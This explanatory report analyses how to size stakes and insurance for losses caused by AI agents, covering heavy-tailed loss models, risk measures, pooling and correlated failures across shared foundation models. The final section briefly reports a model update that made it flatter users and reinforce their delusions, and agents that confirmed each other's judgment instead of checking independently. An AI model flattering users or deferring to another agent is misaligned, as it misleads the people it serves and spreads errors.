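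They are fairly optimistic about insuring such events. By their extrapolation, an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, costing perhaps $200 billion, would occur about once in 206 years, and insurers have survived natural disasters of that size. However, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years. Stopping at $200 billion also leaves out much of the expected loss. A $200 billion event every 206 years averages about $1 billion a year, while an event ten times larger, which they estimate would occur once in 906 years, averages $2.2 billion a year.

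Banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, failed processes and broken systems, may be the closest match for the mistakes of an AI agent inside a firm. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) describes a study by Moscadelli of more than 40,000 such losses in eight lines of business. The tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so. Even with that many losses, it was uncertain for most business lines whether the index was above or below 1.

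According to Chen and colleagues, Ibragimov and co-authors instead derived the range for earthquakes, 0.6 to 1.5, from standard seismic theory. Across these plausible indices, coverage runs from zero to the 93% in the table.

None of these studies measured losses from AI agents. An operator who adopts a tail index of 0.7 from cyber insurance, or 1.2 from a line of banking, assumes that agents fail in a similar way. A record of agents' own losses would take time to become useful, because an estimate needs hundreds of extreme cases and developers replace the underlying models every few months. Until then, an operator would be prudent to test a proposed stake against indices both above and below 1.

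### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Real losses have a ceiling, so their true mean is finite and a finite stake must cover some share of it, though that share can be very small.

Take α = 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million, and assume that no loss can exceed $500 trillion, a round figure meant to stand for all the wealth there is to lose. Counting anything larger as a loss of exactly $500 trillion, the expected loss per accident is

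θ/(1 − α) × [(M/θ)^(1−α) − α],

where M is the ceiling. This comes to about $1.35 billion. The expected payment from a $1 billion stake is still $24 million, or just under 2% of the mean. Covering half of the mean would take a stake of about $50 trillion.

The answer depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Expected loss per accident | Share covered by a $1 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
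| $170 billion (Fukushima) | $121 million | 20% |
| $1 trillion | $208 million | 12% |
| $10 trillion | $417 million | 6% |
| $500 trillion | $1.35 billion | 1.8% |
| $5 quadrillion | $2.7 billion | 0.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling roughly doubles the expected loss and halves the covered share. The tail index matters even more, and the nuclear estimates alone span 0.6 to 0.8. With the ceiling at $500 trillion, lowering the index from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the expected loss from about $270 million to $7.5 billion.

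The result also depends on how the modeller applies the ceiling. Wheatley and colleagues use a formula that leaves out losses above the ceiling instead of counting them at the ceiling. In the $500 trillion example, this lowers the mean by $400 million, to $950 million, and raises the covered share to about 2.5%. The entire difference comes from accidents that reach the ceiling, which are fewer than one in a million in this model.

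Past accidents are little help in choosing a ceiling for losses. If nuclear damage had a natural maximum, the largest losses should bunch near it, and Wheatley and colleagues see no sign of that. They point out that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to a nuclear plant, and that losing such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars. When they treat Fukushima as the worst possible case, they estimate expected nuclear damage worldwide at about $1.5 billion a year. With a ceiling ten times higher, the estimate is about $5.5 billion a year.

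They propose that operators post accident bonds, a form of collateral. Sizing such a bond by expected damage would require choosing between those two figures, or a larger one, without having observed the ceiling. An insurer can avoid this choice by setting a maximum payment in its contract, but the victims or the state then bear any loss above that maximum. Limits on what an AI agent can do, such as a cap on its total spending, are more useful because they reduce the largest possible loss.

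## Premium rules and risk measures when expected loss is infinite

An insurer that covers an operator's accidents needs a rule that turns a loss distribution into a price, which actuaries call a premium principle. Anyone setting a compensation stake needs a risk measure, which turns the distribution into an amount of money to hold. Many standard rules are based on the expected loss and become infinite when it does. The rules that stay finite do so by giving little or no weight to the largest losses.

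### Four premium principles

The simplest principle charges the expected loss, E[X], plus a percentage loading λ:

(1 + λ) × E[X].

The standard deviation principle makes the loading depend on how widely losses vary around their average:

E[X] + λ × SD(X),

where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

The exponential principle comes from utility theory. If an insurer's dislike of losses grows exponentially with their size, the lowest price at which it will accept the risk is

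(1/β) × log E[e^(βX)],

and a larger β means a more cautious insurer.

Distortion principles adjust the probabilities. The expected loss is the area under the curve P(X > x), which is why the previous section could add up a stake's expected payment one dollar at a time. A distortion principle passes each probability through a function h before adding up:

∫ h(P(X > x)) dx, with x running from 0 upwards.

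The function rises from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) credits Denneberg with introducing these premiums in 1994 and Wang with developing them. A simple choice is the power distortion h(s) = s^0.8, which treats a 1% chance as 2.5% and a 10% chance as 16%.

The table compares the four principles using the earlier group of 100 firms with purchasing agents, in which nine lose $10,000 each and one loses $1 million. The expected loss is $10,900 per firm and the standard deviation is about $99,400. The last column gives the tail indices for which each principle's price is finite when the loss is Pareto.

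| Principle | Setting | Price per firm | Finite for a Pareto loss if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 30% loading | $14,200 | α > 1 |
| Standard deviation | λ = 0.1 | $20,800 | α > 2 |
| Exponential | β = 1 per $1 million | $17,900 | never |
| Power distortion | h(s) = s^0.8 | $26,500 | α > 1.25 |

The settings are arbitrary, so the ranking of the prices means little. How much each price rises with a larger worst case matters more. If the unlucky firm lost $10 million instead of $1 million, the expected value price would rise about ninefold, to $131,000. The exponential price would rise three-hundredfold, to $5.4 million, more than half the largest possible loss.

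### Which prices become infinite

For a Pareto loss with tail index α, the expected value principle gives an infinite premium only when α is 1 or below, where the mean is infinite. The standard deviation principle gives one whenever α is 2 or below, because the variance is infinite. For example, with α = 1.5 and a smallest loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $3 million but the standard deviation premium is infinite. The exponential principle gives an infinite premium for every α, because e^(βx) grows faster than the Pareto density shrinks.

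Each distortion principle has to be checked separately, because some give an infinite price even when the expected loss is finite. Applied to a Pareto loss, the power distortion turns (θ/x)^α into (θ/x)^(0.8α), so the insurer prices the loss as if its tail index were a fifth lower. A loss with α = 1.2 has a finite mean of 6θ, but the distortion lowers its index to 0.96, which makes the price infinite. Wang's later transform, h(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + λ), where Φ is the normal distribution function and λ is positive, raises small probabilities more gently and gives a finite price whenever α is above 1.

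If the expected loss is infinite, every concave distortion gives an infinite price. A concave function bends downwards, so if h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, it never falls below the straight line h(s) = s. Each adjusted probability is therefore at least as large as the real one, which makes the price at least as large as the expected loss.

A distortion that shrinks small probabilities can give a finite price even when the expected loss is infinite. With h(s) = s², the price equals the expected value of the smaller of two independent losses. For α = 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million, the price is $3.5 million. But under the same rule, each firm in the purchasing example would pay $199 to cover an expected loss of $10,900, so an insurer that used it would soon be bankrupt.

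### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

Value at Risk (VaR) is the quantile under another name. At level p,

VaR_p(X) = the smallest t for which P(X ≤ t) ≥ p.

Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases beyond that level:

ES_p(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from p to 1.

In the purchasing example, the 99% VaR is $10,000 however large the worst loss is, but ES equals that worst loss, $1 million.

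For a Pareto loss, VaR_p = θ × (1 − p)^(−1/α). Integrating this gives

ES_p = α/(α − 1) × VaR_p if α is above 1,

and infinity otherwise. ES is twice VaR at α = 2, six times at 1.2 and eleven times at 1.1. The table assumes an operator with exactly one accident a year and a smallest loss of $1 million.

| α | VaR, 99% | VaR, 99.5% | VaR, 99.9% | ES, 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | $14 million | $32 million | $28 million |
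| 1.2 | $46 million | $83 million | $316 million | $496 million |
| 1.1 | $66 million | $124 million | $534 million | $1.4 billion |
| 1 | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion | infinite |
| 0.7 | $720 million | $1.9 billion | $19 billion | infinite |

An infinite ES can't be used even to compare risks. Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, add two Pareto losses with an index of 0.8. The ES and the exponential price of the total are both infinite whether the two losses rise together, occur independently or move in opposite directions, so a regulator using either rule could not tell which arrangement is worse. Chen and Wang suggest ranking such losses by subtracting one from the other at each quantile and adding up the differences. If one agent's losses are twice another's at every quantile, this method ranks the first agent as more dangerous,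 but it doesn't produce a stake for either.

VaR is always finite, but the losses above it can be far larger. At α = 2, one in ten losses above VaR is more than 3.2 times VaR. At α = 0.7, one in ten is more than 27 times VaR.

VaR can also miss a rare catastrophe altogether. In the earlier $10 billion example, a precaution cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. Without the precaution, VaR at the 99.5% level is $10 billion. With it, VaR is zero, because 99.5% of years pass without an accident. ES is $10 billion in both cases. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident precisely enough to tell 0.4% from 0.6%, yet under a VaR rule that difference would determine whether the operator posts $10 billion or nothing.

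### Why VaR is not coherent

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible risk measure, and called measures that meet them coherent. A loss that is always at least as large as another must not get a lower risk figure. Adding a certain loss of $1 million must raise the figure by $1 million. Doubling every loss must double the figure. The figure for two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate figures, a condition called subadditivity.

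VaR meets the first three conditions but can violate subadditivity. Suppose two subsidiaries of one operator each have an independent 0.4% chance a year of causing a $10 billion accident. At the 99.5% level, each has a VaR of zero, but their combined VaR is $10 billion because the chance of at least one accident is almost 0.8%. An operator could therefore avoid the whole stake by splitting its business in two, without reducing the danger.

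Heavy tails can cause the same violation without any threshold effect. In *Multivariate extremes and the aggregation of dependent risks*, Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich (2009) recall an example of two independent Pareto losses with tail index 0.5, where the VaR of the sum exceeds the sum of the VaRs at every level. If the smallest possible loss is $1 million, each loss has a 99% VaR of $10 billion, but their total has a 99% VaR of almost $40 billion. For n such losses with tail index α, the ratio of the total's VaR to the sum of the individual VaRs approaches n^(1/α − 1) at very high levels, which is above 1 whenever α is below 1.

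Subadditivity can hold for some infinite-mean risks. In elliptical distributions, one family that Embrechts and colleagues discuss, large gains on one position offset large losses on another. Investment returns may behave this way, but accidents by AI agents produce no comparable gains, so an operator cannot count on the offset.

ES is coherent and VaR isn't because only ES has a concave distortion function. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* cites Hardy and Wirch's result that a distortion measure is coherent if and only if its distortion function h is concave. At the 99.5% level, ES multiplies each probability by 200 and caps the result at 1, which is a concave function. VaR replaces every probability above 0.5% with 1 and every smaller one with 0, and this jump makes its function non-concave.

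A coherent distortion measure is never below the expected loss, so someone sizing a stake for infinite-mean losses can't have both coherence and a finite answer. In *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables*, Delbaen (2009) showed more generally that if a coherent risk measure, or a close relative of one, covers losses without a finite mean, it must be infinite for some of them. VaR avoids this only because it isn't subadditive.

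### Banks' experience with operational risk

Banks faced this difficulty when regulators asked them to hold capital against operational losses. Under the Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model, known as the loss distribution approach. For each business line and type of loss, the bank estimated how often losses occurred and how large they were, calculated a one-year 99.9% VaR, and added up the results.

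Adding the VaRs is cautious only if VaR is subadditive, even though the sum makes no allowance for the chance that the bank's business lines will have their bad years at different times. For eight independent business lines, each with a tail index of 0.7, the formula from Embrechts and colleagues gives a VaR for the total of about 2.4 times the sum of the individual VaRs.

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined how such extremely heavy tails affect diversification and risk management in general. The concern was practical, because most of the business lines in Moscadelli's study had tail indices below 1. A single line with an infinite mean makes the whole bank's expected loss infinite, even if every other line has a finite mean.

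The 99.9% level made matters worse, because a quantile further out in the tail relies more on extrapolation and depends more on the estimated tail index. Moscadelli's estimates of the index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. If the smallest possible loss is $1 million and there is one loss a year, the 99% VaR is 16 times as large with an index of 0.7 as with an index of 1.2, and the 99.9% VaR is 61 times as large.

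### Choosing a quantile

Whoever sets the collateral can still require an amount equal to a chosen quantile of the loss distribution. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, is the obvious precedent. It sets capital at the 99.5% value-at-risk (VaR) over one year, so in principle an insurer that meets the standard would exhaust its capital in no more than one year in 200.

When tails are heavy, the required stake depends largely on the chosen confidence level. Moving from 99.5% to 99.9% raises the stake from $14 million to $32 million at α = 2, and from $1.9 billion to $19 billion at α = 0.7. Accident data cannot determine the right level, because it depends on how often society is willing to let stakes fall short.

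Solvency II also suits insurers better than it would suit AI operators. An insurer's policies usually have limits, which cut off much of the tail, and supervisors can intervene as its capital runs down. An operator's liability to strangers may have no limit. If 1,000 operators with a tail index of 0.7 each had one accident a year and posted the 99.5% stake of $1.9 billion, about five accidents a year would cost more than the stake, and about one every two years would cost more than $50 billion.

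Switzerland's solvency test instead uses ES at the 99% level, which accounts for losses beyond the quantile. But Chen and colleagues report that the test's default tail indices for most major damage insurance range from 1 to 2, with a value of 1 for some aircraft insurance. At a tail index of 1, ES is infinite unless something caps the loss.

Range VaR, a compromise that Chen and Wang mention among the measures that remain usable, averages VaR between two levels and leaves out everything above the upper one. At α = 0.7, the average between 99% and 99.9% is $3.1 billion. Raising the upper level to 99.99% increases the average to $10.5 billion, so whoever sets the upper level still largely determines the stake.

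### Pricing a capped layer

An insurer can avoid infinite prices by covering a single layer, for instance the part of each accident's cost between $10 million and $100 million. It then pays at most $90 million per accident, and all four premium principles give finite prices. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the expected payment per accident is $430,000 at α = 1.5, $1.2 million at 1.2 and $6.6 million at 0.7. The range is wide, but an insurer could base its price on the highest of the three and stay in business.

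The premium does not account for the part of a loss above $100 million, which someone else must bear. A low premium for capped cover is therefore not evidence that the activity is safe.

A modeller can also cap the loss distribution itself. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* assumes that losses have a remote but finite maximum, and uses a smooth transformation instead of cutting off the distribution. ES is then finite but depends on the assumed maximum. Raising a simple ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, for example, increases the 99.5% ES at α = 0.7 from about $38 billion to about $163 billion.

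Capping losses doesn't necessarily make VaR subadditive either. Ibragimov and Walden (2007) proved in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that spreading risk can still increase VaR if the cap is high enough.

### Using several tail indices

Across the plausible tail indices from banking, the 99.5% stake ranges from $83 million at α = 1.2 to $1.9 billion at α = 0.7. Publishing both figures is more honest than publishing one, but the operator can post only one stake, and choosing the highest figure bases that stake on the most pessimistic model.

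Weighting the models by their plausibility seems fairer, and it works for quantiles and capped layers but not for prices based on the mean. Suppose a regulator is 95% confident that α is 2 and gives a 5% chance to 0.7. The 99.5% VaR of the combined distribution is $34 million, compared with $14 million if the regulator were certain that α is 2. At the 99.9% level, the 5% chance raises the stake from $32 million to about $270 million. The expected loss is infinite, and it would be even if the regulator gave the heavier tail a weight of one in a million.

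The weights are also judgements, and the stake is sensitive to them. But this approach has an advantage over a single best estimate, because the regulator has to state how much doubt the stake allows for, and others can challenge that number.

### Adding a margin for model error

A regulator can base the margin on the standard error of the estimated tail index. Suppose 36 extreme losses give an estimate of 1.2. The standard error is 0.2, so a cautious regulator might use 0.8, two standard errors lower. The 99.5% stake then rises from $83 million to $752 million. With so few extreme losses, the margin is eight times the original stake.

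This margin covers only the error from a small sample. It assumes the losses follow a power law and that next year's agents will fail the same way as the agents in the record. If developers give the agents new powers, such as access to clients' bank accounts, even thousands of old losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

A regulator might instead double the calculated stake as a safety margin. If α is 2, doubling a stake that covers 99.5% of accidents cuts the chance that an accident exceeds it from 0.5% to 0.125%. If α is 0.7, the chance falls only to 0.31%, and the operator would have to post more than seven times the original stake to get the same fourfold reduction.

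## When pooling independent losses increases risk

Operators that cannot afford a large enough stake on their own could pool their stakes in one fund that pays for any accident a member's agents cause. Each member would then bear an equal share of the total losses instead of all of its own. Pooling greatly reduces the collateral each member needs when losses are ordinary, but it can increase that collateral when losses have an infinite mean, even if the accidents are independent.

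### Why pooling usually works

In the earlier example, nine in 100 purchasing firms lose $10,000 a year and one loses $1 million. A firm on its own needs $1 million to be sure it can pay. If 10,000 firms with independent losses form a pool, they can expect about 100 large losses and 900 small ones a year, an average of $10,900 per firm. If every firm contributes $14,000, the pool falls short in one or two years in a thousand.

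This works because the average of independent losses with the same finite mean approaches that mean as their number grows (the law of large numbers). If the standard deviation is also finite, the average of n losses has a standard deviation of SD(X)/√n, so pooling 10,000 firms cuts it from $99,400 to $994. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2006), in *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk Transfer*, call this "the insurance principle of economizing on collateral through diversification".

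Pooling still reduces risk when the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, though the benefit grows more slowly as members join. For Pareto losses with a tail index between 1 and 2, the stake each member needs at a very high confidence level shrinks roughly by the factor n^(1/α − 1) from the previous section. Halving the stake takes eight members at α = 1.5, 64 at 1.2 and 2,048 at 1.1. At α = 1.1, pooling across an industry of a dozen operators would cut each stake by only about a fifth.

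### Lévy-distributed losses

The Lévy distribution has a tail index of 0.5, and it describes how long a randomly wandering particle takes to reach a given point for the first time. Let X be the time the particle takes to reach a mark one metre away. To reach a mark n metres away, it must first reach each mark in between, and these n stages take independent times with the same distribution as X. But random wandering needs n² times as long to cover n times the distance. Therefore

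X₁ + … + Xₙ has the same distribution as n²X,

and, dividing by n, the average has the same distribution as nX.

Now let X be the cost of an operator's accidents. Suppose an operator on its own needs a $1 billion stake to be 99% sure of covering its losses. If ten such operators split their losses equally, each needs a $10 billion stake to be equally sure, so together they would have to post $100 billion instead of $10 billion.

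Pooling cuts each loss to a tenth before it reaches a member, but it exposes the member to ten times as many losses. A member's share of one loss exceeds x only if the loss itself exceeds 10x, which for a Pareto loss is 10^(−α) times as likely as exceeding x. When x is very large, a member who owes more than x almost always owes it because of a single huge loss. Pooling therefore multiplies the member's chance of owing more than x by about 10 × 10^(−α), or 10^(1−α).

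| Tail index α | Chance of owing more than a very large amount, pool of ten versus alone | Stake needed at a very high confidence level, pool of ten versus alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 times | 0.3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.3 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.2 | 0.6 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | about the same | about the same |
| 0.7 | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Tail-index estimates for nuclear and cyber losses mostly fall in the part of the table where pooling does harm.

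### The stochastic-dominance theorem

These factors are approximations for very large amounts. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved an exact result for amounts of every size. Let X, X₁, …, Xₙ be Pareto losses with the same smallest loss and the same tail index, at most 1, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent. If an operator takes shares w₁, …, wₙ of these losses, and the shares add up to 1, then

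X ≤st w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ.

The symbol ≤st stands for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every amount x,

P(X > x) ≤ P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x).

The inequality is strict for every x above the smallest loss, provided the operator takes a share in at least two losses. Pooling therefore makes an operator more likely to owe more than its stake, for any stake above the smallest loss. For example, with α = 1 and a smallest loss of $1 million, an operator alone has a 10% chance of owing more than $10 million. If it splits losses equally with one partner, the chance rises to 11.5%.

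The proof for two losses with α = 1 is short. Measure losses in units of the smallest one, so that P(X > x) = 1/x. The first loss is at least 1, so the operator's share is sure to reach x if the second loss is at least δ = (x − w₁)/w₂, which has probability 1/δ. If the second loss is smaller than δ, it is still at least 1, so the share reaches x whenever the first loss is at least (x − w₂)/w₁. The probability of that is w₁/(x − w₂), which is more than w₁/x. Altogether, the probability of reaching x is more than

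1/δ + (1 − 1/δ) × w₁/x = 1/x.

More partners can then join one at a time. A smaller tail index makes the large losses even larger, so the comparison gets worse for the pool.

When the pooled loss stochastically dominates the single loss, it is larger at every quantile, so any operator who prefers smaller losses to larger ones would rather stay out of the pool, whatever their attitude to risk. This cannot happen with finite-mean losses, because pooling leaves each member's expected loss unchanged, and two losses with the same finite mean cannot differ in the same direction at every quantile. Pooling finite-mean losses makes each member's loss less variable, which a cautious operator likes and a risk-seeking one may not.

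Chen and colleagues point out that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility assigns a value of minus infinity to both pooling and not pooling, and so cannot rank them. In later work on risk exchange, they observe that limited liability can make both values finite, in which case the person strictly prefers not to pool. They also find that operators who each start with one such loss may swap whole losses but will not divide them. Outside investors who have no such losses and tolerate risk better could still take on some of the operators' losses, which would benefit both sides.

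The theorem also holds when each loss occurs only after some rare triggering event, whether or not the same event triggers several losses.

Victims as a group, however, never lose from pooling. If ten operators each hold a separate $1 billion stake and one causes a $5 billion accident, the victims receive $1 billion, whereas a joint fund would pay the full $5 billion. A regulator that cares mainly about compensation might therefore require a pool that every operator would rather avoid. But a careless operator in an equal pool of ten bears only a tenth of each payment, which weakens deterrence unless the fund can charge the operator that caused the accident.

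### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when losses are independent and identically Pareto distributed with an index of at most 1, each additional equal partner leaves every member of the pool worse off. Each member is therefore worse off in a pool of 100 than in a pool of ten.

Real operators also differ in size and danger. Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, therefore compares a pool with a lottery in which an operator bears one whole loss, chosen at random with probabilities equal to its shares in the pool. The pool is worse than the lottery if scaling a loss down to a share w reduces the chance of exceeding any amount by less than a factor of w:

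w × P(X > x) ≤ P(wX > x).

This has to hold for every loss and for every combined share of some but not all of the losses. Independent Pareto losses with indices of at most 1 meet the condition even if their indices and smallest possible losses differ. As a result, an insurer and a reinsurer can both be better off if the reinsurer has a 30% chance of paying a loss in full than if it pays 30% of every loss.

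An infinite mean alone does not guarantee these results. In the coin game described earlier, a single player has a 25% chance of a payout of at least $8, but the chance falls to 23.8% if three players average their payouts. An operator that owed such payouts would therefore be slightly less likely to owe $8 or more in a pool of three, although a pool of two or four would not lower its chance of exceeding any given amount. Vincent gives a similar example with losses in whole units. A 90–10 split lowers the chance of exceeding 1.9 units from 50% to 46%, but equal shares do not lower the chance of exceeding any given amount.

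Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that build up over time through random jumps. Let g(x) be the rate at which jumps larger than 1/x arrive. For a broad class of such processes, pooling is harmful over every period and for every choice of shares exactly when there are no negative jumps, meaning no offsetting gains, and

g(x + y) ≤ g(x) + g(y).

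If g(x) = x^α, as for a power law, this is true when α is at most 1. But Liu and Mao show that the dominance can hold for one loss and fail for another with the same tail. They also construct a process for which the dominance fails over a short period but holds over any sufficiently long one. An estimated tail index below 1 is therefore good evidence that pooling makes extreme shortfalls more likely, but weaker evidence about moderate ones.

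### The nondiversification trap

Insurers may also avoid pooling when a large pool would work well. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market in which insurers refuse to cover catastrophes or join a reinsurance market, even though together they have enough capital to share the risk fully. This can happen when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose no more than they invested.

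For a simpler example, suppose each insurer has $1 billion of capital and could cover one region, and each region independently has a 1% chance a year of a $10 billion catastrophe. The insurers must keep their chance of failing to pay below 0.5% a year, the Solvency II standard.

| Insurers in the pool | Cost to each insurer per catastrophe | Yearly chance that each cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
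| 2 | $5 billion | 2.0% |
| 5 | $2 billion | 4.9% |
| 9 | $1.1 billion | 8.6% |
| 15 | $670 million | 1.0% |
| 20 | $500 million | 0.1% |

An insurer that joins with one other gets no more premium than before, but it is twice as likely to lose all its capital. Its share of a $10 billion loss falls to $5 billion, which still exceeds its $1 billion of capital, and it is now exposed to losses in a second region as well. With twenty or more members, the chance of failure stays below 0.5%. An insurer should therefore join if it expects nineteen others to join, but not if it expects only one or two. As a result, the market can remain without insurance even though twenty willing insurers with $20 billion between them could provide it.

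This is a coordination failure, and Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could fix it by ensuring that the insurers share the risk. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) gives the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund and African Risk Capacity as examples of large catastrophe pools, which it says usually combine distant regions or different perils to keep losses close to independent.

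For frontier AI, Trout suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, or threatening to make insurers cover the risk jointly. Insurers told him that a few of them might each offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of about 6–10% of the policy limit. The mandate he has in mind would require roughly $2 billion or more of cover.

But few companies develop frontier AI, so a central body has few operators to bring together. Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, find that insurers covering many kinds of risk suit markets with many essentially independent risks, while insurers covering only one kind do better where risks are few, unequal or correlated.

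A central body also cannot solve the infinite-mean case by recruiting more members. In the trap, the pool becomes safe once the twentieth insurer joins, but with independent, infinite-mean Pareto losses, every additional insurer increases the risk to the others. The central body would have to bring in outside capital or limit the losses.

### How large a pool must be when losses have a cap

Real losses have a ceiling and therefore a finite mean. By the law of large numbers, pooling them eventually reduces risk again, but the pool may have to be very large.

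Suppose no single loss can exceed a cap C, and n operators share equally. In their work on risk exchange, Chen and colleagues prove that pooling still makes each member more likely to owe more than any amount up to C/n. Below that amount the cap has no effect, because one loss that reaches the cap already costs every member at least C/n. For pooling to make a stake of B less likely to fall short, the pool therefore needs

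n > C/B.

With a $10 billion cap and a $100 million stake, the pool must have more than 100 members to reduce risk, but just over 100 is not enough. With a smallest loss of $1 million, α = 0.7 and one accident per operator a year, an operator alone has a 4% chance of owing more than $100 million. In a pool of 100, the chance is above 14%, because a single loss at the cap uses up every member's stake. An approximate calculation suggests that the pool begins to reduce the chance only at about 400 members.

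A stake below the expected loss is never adequate, no matter how many operators join. With a cap of $500 trillion and the same tail index, the expected loss is the $1.35 billion per accident calculated earlier. For a $1 billion stake, the formula requires at least 500,000 members, but in a pool large enough to average out the losses, each member would owe about $1.35 billion almost every year.

Pooling infinite-mean Pareto losses can help only if the cap applies to each accident before the members divide the cost. If the cap instead limits what each member pays after sharing, as limited liability does, pooling remains harmful at every pool size. With a contractual limit of $1 billion per accident, the minimum pool size for a $100 million stake falls from more than 100 members to more than ten, but the pool does not cover the part of any loss above $1 billion.

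## Correlated failures across AI agents

Even when every loss is small and capped, a pool can fail if one cause makes many of its members' agents fail at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. It is a particular concern for AI agents because thousands of firms can run their agents on the same model.

### A thousand agents with one shared defect

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If they fail independently, about ten fail in an average year, and a shared fund of about $21 million covers all the losses in 99.9% of years. Each operator contributes $21,000.

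Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a defect that all of them share. Each year, the defect has a 0.5% chance of making all 1,000 agents fail, and each agent also has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own. The expected loss is still about $10 million a year, but a $1 billion loss now happens about once in 200 years. To cover 99.9% of years, the fund must hold $1 billion, or $1 million per operator, which is what each would need without a pool.

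As in the earlier Value at Risk examples, a fund sized by a quantile can be too small to cover a rare catastrophe. At 99% confidence, the fund would need $18 million for the independent agents but only $12 million for the agents with the shared defect. Even at 99.9%, it would need only about $21 million if the defect caused 5% of each agent's risk and so struck once in 2,000 years. If the defect did strike, 98% of the losses would go unpaid.

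A formula shows why more members don't help. If each loss has standard deviation σ and any two losses have correlation ρ, the average of n losses has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the pool grows, but the first stays the same. By this measure, n correlated agents diversify as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the shared-defect example ρ is about 0.5, so the 1,000 agents diversify only as well as about two independent agents. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they would diversify only as well as about 91.

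### What agents have in common

The most obvious shared component is the foundation model, the large general-purpose model that a developer builds an agent on. If the provider introduces a flaw, every agent that uses the model may inherit it. Trout and colleagues give the example of a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Withdrawing a model can also cause trouble, since many businesses then have to switch to a replacement at the same time.

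Agents also share tools and cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. Researchers also found one vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. An attacker who finds a weakness common to all current models could attack agents that don't share a supplier. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so old flaws have less time to build up.

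Agents can influence each other as well. In one study that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake, but they then confirmed their judgment by agreeing with each other instead of checking independently. If one had been wrong, the other might have adopted its mistake. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such group failures full-time.

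Losses can accumulate across operators without a shared technical cause. A single court ruling that widens liability for AI agents could raise the cost of incidents for every operator at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

### How concentrated the market is

Trout and colleagues state that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. One of their two sources is Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a report on how businesses use generative AI. It gives Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total.

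These figures measure how much companies use language models through the providers' programming interfaces, or how much they spend on them, not how many agents they deploy. Menlo estimated them from a survey of about 500 American decision-makers and its own model of the market. In the same report, Menlo classified only 16% of enterprise deployments as true agents, which plan, act and adapt to the results. Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic (TechBriefly, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025).

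Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025), which draws on usage of Langfuse's software, puts the same three providers at about 76%, down from about 90% a year earlier. The two datasets cover different customers and differ on which provider leads, but both show a concentrated market. Neither is recent enough to describe the market in late 2026.

Two practices limit the damage from a single provider. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it helps much less when the agent keeps working and makes bad payments, because nobody knows to switch.

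### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several experiments suggest that spreading agents across providers reduces operators' accumulation risk, but by less than it would if models from different companies failed independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. An operator that diversifies among the best models may therefore gain less than one that adds a weaker model.

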